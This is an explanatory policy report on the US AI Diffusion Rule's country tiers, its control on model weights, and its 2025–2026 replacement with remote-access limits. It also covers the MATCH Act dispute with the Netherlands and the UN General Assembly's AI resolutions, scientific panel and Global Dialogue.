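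"National" status was mainly for companies from middle-tier countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security set their limits about one generation, or twelve months, behind the computing power it expected the most advanced models to need. Applicants had to meet conditions on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

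This route made the country caps much less severe than they looked. By 2027 a single approved operator could have had more than six times the computing power that the standard cap allowed all unapproved buyers in a country combined, and several operators could qualify in the same country. The main restriction was that operators needed American approval and had to meet security standards to build on that scale.

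### The control on model weights

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training, and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a licence to export unpublished weights if training had used at least 10²⁶ operations, with a presumption that it would deny applications for countries outside the top tier. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could still store weights abroad, except in the bottom tier, if they met security conditions.

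The control exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would need to steal them. This meant the control would have loosened as open models improved. It did not restrict customers who used a model over the internet, so a Brazilian company could use an American model without holding its weights.

### Were the tiers justified?

BIS's most concrete argument was that a worldwide licence requirement would help officials detect diversion, including purchases through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, by showing them where large quantities of chips were going. Approved operators would also have to protect their data centres against theft. BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and partner countries so that officials would have time to understand each generation of models before the means to build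 them spread.

The rule would have made large purchases easier to trace, but a smuggler could still split one among several front companies, each ordering within the 1,700-chip allowance. Anthropic, which supported the rule, asked BIS in April 2025 to lower the allowance for this reason.

Nvidia objected most forcefully. In January 2025 Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and argued that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers and push customers towards other suppliers. The complaint about gaming computers was overstated, because an exception covered chips not designed or marketed for data centres in all countries outside the bottom tier. The risk of losing customers was more serious because, although Chinese firms had few chips to export in 2025, limits lasting through 2027 and beyond gave buyers a reason to look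 for alternatives.

In the European Union, ten member states were in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle. The European Commission said the same month that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods normally move freely. A German buyer using the top-tier exception had to promise not to pass chips to a Polish company without BIS's permission.

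A company from a partner country could still build a data centre in Warsaw if it had universal status, but that did little for a Polish company that wanted its own. BIS said it had chosen partners for their safeguards against diversion and for how well their companies could use AI to advance shared interests, but those criteria gave middle-tier governments no clear steps to becoming partners.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a narrower objection in February 2025. He supported the security standards but wanted the quantity limits removed, arguing that the limits would lead friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel to conclude that they could not rely on American supply. His proposal was probably the best compromise on offer, because security standards address theft and diversion directly, whereas a numerical cap also limits honest buyers. But removing the caps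 would have abandoned BIS's aim of keeping the largest clusters among partners.

### From tiers to named countries

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Trump administration turned to separate deals. Reuters reported that week on a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year, about ten times the number of H100s the old cap would have allowed over three years. The first large approvals, in November 2025, were much smaller. The Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, or their equivalent, for each of two companies, one Emirati and one Saudi.

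The tiers nevertheless remained in the regulations. eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows that the Code of Federal Regulations still contained the top-tier exception in August 2026. BIS formally removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, including the control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept an exception for companies that make and store chips, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

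The new rule restored the licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence, although the exporter must report the sales. This gives American-owned data centres in Malaysia an advantage over Malaysian-owned ones.

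The same rule limits remote access by Chinese companies. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or with owners there. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS combines the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

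Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the legality of past arrangements can be contested. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS measure.

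### The MATCH Act

The dispute over chipmaking tools has moved to Congress, where a bipartisan bill, the MATCH Act, would target immersion DUV machines and support for equipment already delivered to China, both gaps in the 2023 allied rules. The bill would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). In 2022, by contrast, Washington restricted its own companies before asking others to follow.

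The Dutch government has rejected the US MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Members of the Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress that Washington could undermine the technological advantage it wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

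The Dutch argument rests on both principle and a large commercial interest. The MATCH Act's supporters have a point about servicing, because a ban on new machines does little about the hundreds already in China. But American pressure works best when the allied government agrees to enforce the resulting controls, since its officials grant the licences and inspect the exports. On 5 December, The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten would appeal directly to Congress, and described growing concern in Europe.

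Three days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the measure might be delayed until the new year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the measure.

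## Why did Washington also lead a universal UN resolution on AI?

The chip controls depended on the few countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools. But standards for how people build and use AI need much wider support, including from China, whose companies develop many of the leading models. So while BIS was tightening the controls, American diplomats took a separate proposal to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote.

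### What the Assembly agreed

The United States wrote the first draft of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The version circulated on 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors, including the United States but not China or India. Both countries joined before the Assembly adopted the text on 21 March, when the United States had 123 co-sponsors, according to PBS's *The UN adopts a resolution* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) called China's decision to co-sponsor a win for American diplomats.

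The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which shows only that no government disliked the text enough to demand one. Russia, for example, did not sponsor the resolution but let it pass. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, overstated the agreement when she said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice".

Much of the text concerns safety. It encourages governments to promote testing before release, ways for users to report flaws and incidents, and labels such as watermarks on AI-generated content. The firmest paragraph calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

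The resolution's other main subject is the gap between rich and poor countries. The Assembly resolved to close "digital divides" and called on governments to help developing countries with funding, training, infrastructure and technology. This help was to include building their ability to "harness data and compute resources", which goes beyond access to finished products. But technology transfer was to happen only "on mutually agreed terms", so any owner of the technology could refuse.

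The preamble limits the resolution to AI "in the non-military domain". Washington was promoting a separate declaration on military AI, which it had drafted alone. Fifty-four countries had endorsed that declaration by the time of the law-journal note *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the human rights group ARTICLE 19 objected to treating military AI separately, arguing that military systems need safety and trustworthiness standards at least as much as civilian ones.

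The resolution is not binding and, according to the note, creates no rules and starts no process for drafting a treaty. ARTICLE 19 also complained that the paragraphs on the digital divide relied on "stronger partnerships" when countries urgently needed funding commitments.

### What Washington gained

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order directing officials to lead the creation of a strong international framework for AI. By writing the first General Assembly resolution on AI, the United States put its own vocabulary, including the order's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", into a text that later UN negotiators would start from.

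Washington also faced competition from China. On 18 October 2023, one day after BIS announced its second round of chip controls, Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and promised developing countries a larger voice. An American resolution about development gave Washington something to offer those countries too.

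The offer committed the United States to little, since a non-binding text could not force it to share chips or change export rules, but that does not make the offer insincere. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports the American representative's statement that her country had engaged with more than 120 others on the text. In September 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that eight American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would together commit more than $100 million to AI access, skills and data in developing countries.

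### How the resolution differed from the controls

| | Resolution 78/265 | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | All 193 UN members, including China and Russia | The United States and selected partners, with China as the main target |
| Legal force | None | Binding on anyone who deals in items under US jurisdiction |
| Subject | How governments and companies develop and use civilian AI | Who can obtain advanced chips, memory and chipmaking tools |
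| Enforcement | None | Licences, the Entity List, fines and prosecution |

The chip coalition and the UN have very different memberships. Taiwan was in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule but has no seat at the UN. China could sponsor the UN resolution even though it was barred from buying the restricted chips.

Kenya was one of the original sponsors of resolution 78/265. At that time, a Kenyan company could import Nvidia's best processors without an American licence, because Kenya was not on any of the country lists that BIS used in 2023. But ten months later, the AI Diffusion Rule put Kenya in the middle tier. If the rule had taken effect, Kenyan buyers without special approval would have shared a national cap of about 49,900 H100s.

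Kenya would probably have run short of money before it reached that cap. At $25,000 each, 49,900 chips would cost more than $1.2 billion, not counting buildings or electricity, and an American cloud company could have built there outside the cap. India, another co-sponsor, was much closer to the cap, since its government's AI programme alone had lined up about 34,000 processors by May 2025, although many were less powerful than an H100.

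In March 2024 Washington promised to help Kenya gain access to AI, but in January 2025 it proposed a cap on the country's advanced hardware. Even if the cap had never stopped a purchase, it would have changed Kenya's position by letting Washington decide how much hardware Kenya could have.

### Do the two policies fit together?

American officials presented the resolution as a minimum on which countries could build. Before its adoption, Sullivan said it would represent global support for "a baseline set of principles", according to The Press and Journal. The law-journal note quotes Vice President Kamala Harris as saying it set out a path on which every country could "both seize the promise and manage the risks of AI". Sullivan's small yard was meant to leave room for cooperation on everything outside it.

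On this view, a country can share in AI's benefits without owning a large cluster of chips. A Kenyan hospital, for example, could use an American model over the internet. Controls on a few processors would address theft, smuggling and military use, which a voluntary resolution cannot prevent.

The argument works well for a hospital but less well for a Kenyan company that wants to train its own model. The resolution covered the design and development of AI as well as its use, and developers need chips.

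China based its criticism on this question of access. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), again without a vote. It focuses on training, infrastructure and technical help for developing countries. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) quotes Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, as saying that most people, especially in those countries, had not yet had real access to AI.

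The resolution says that states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI. It also calls on the international community to provide "a fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which it defines to include sale and procurement. A rule that ranks countries by how many chips they can buy is hard to reconcile with that language.

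Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* described the result as a diplomatic win for Beijing. But the American resolution already contained almost the same words, although in it governments only recognised a need for more collaboration to promote such an environment. China turned wording that Washington had written or accepted into a direct request, and the United States then co-sponsored China's resolution.

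Washington could agree to the Chinese text without contradicting its own law. Like the US-led resolution, it is non-binding and limited to civilian AI, and its paragraph on business conditions refers to AI systems without mentioning chips. Another paragraph warns that actions "inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development. China can apply this to American controls, but the United States could agree to the sentence because it considers its controls lawful.

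Fu thanked the United States for its positive role, then strongly criticised a proposed Treasury rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and computer chips, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. China weakened his case five months after the resolution by banning sales of gallium and germanium to the United States alone.

Many developing countries supported both the US and Chinese resolutions, and Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of each. Developing countries could accept help from either power, and neither text required them to take a position on export controls. Washington and Beijing also kept their UN diplomacy separate from their trade policy. When Biden met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House cited the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's resolutions as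 a basis for further talks, and the two leaders agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, BIS issued its third round of chip controls.

The American case was stronger before January 2025. Until then the controls fell mainly on China, and much of the developing world could buy chips freely, so Washington could plausibly offer wider access to AI while denying hardware to a rival. The worldwide caps announced that month applied to dozens of countries that had sponsored the resolution and posed little danger themselves.

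That conflict has shrunk since the Trump administration abandoned the caps, but it remains. All five countries that BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026 had co-sponsored resolution 78/265.

### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the Assembly went on to set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years and publish an annual report, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. The Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments discuss it with companies, researchers and civil society.

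By then the United States had turned against the process it helped start. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the members 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said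 it objected to the Russian nominee.

The American objection exaggerated the powers of the panel, which can assess evidence but cannot regulate. It also separated Washington from much of its chip coalition. The European Union, which includes the Netherlands, welcomed the panel in a statement that South Korea, Australia and Canada supported. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote and asked that developing countries be fairly included in shaping AI governance.

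The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also said that governments need evidence to act well, but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

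Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, which ended on 7 July. Participants called for an inclusive global system of AI governance and for a move from abstract ethics to practical measures, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Such calls don't settle who would pay for wider access or how anyone would enforce a standard. Governments had also left both questions unanswered in 2024.

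The consensus of 2024 had broken down by late November 2026, when the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's release. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives 42 abstentions.

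The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. This time many of its allies opposed the text too. The EU complained that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, while Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules.

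Коммерсантъ quotes a sentence from the draft, on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, that closely matches one in the American resolution of 2024, so the wording was not always the problem. But Russia had sponsored the draft with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, and its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as support for a digital future free of dictates from certain countries and corporations.

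Zambia, an early sponsor of both 2024 resolutions, abstained. It said nobody had secured the resources poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue. The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December.
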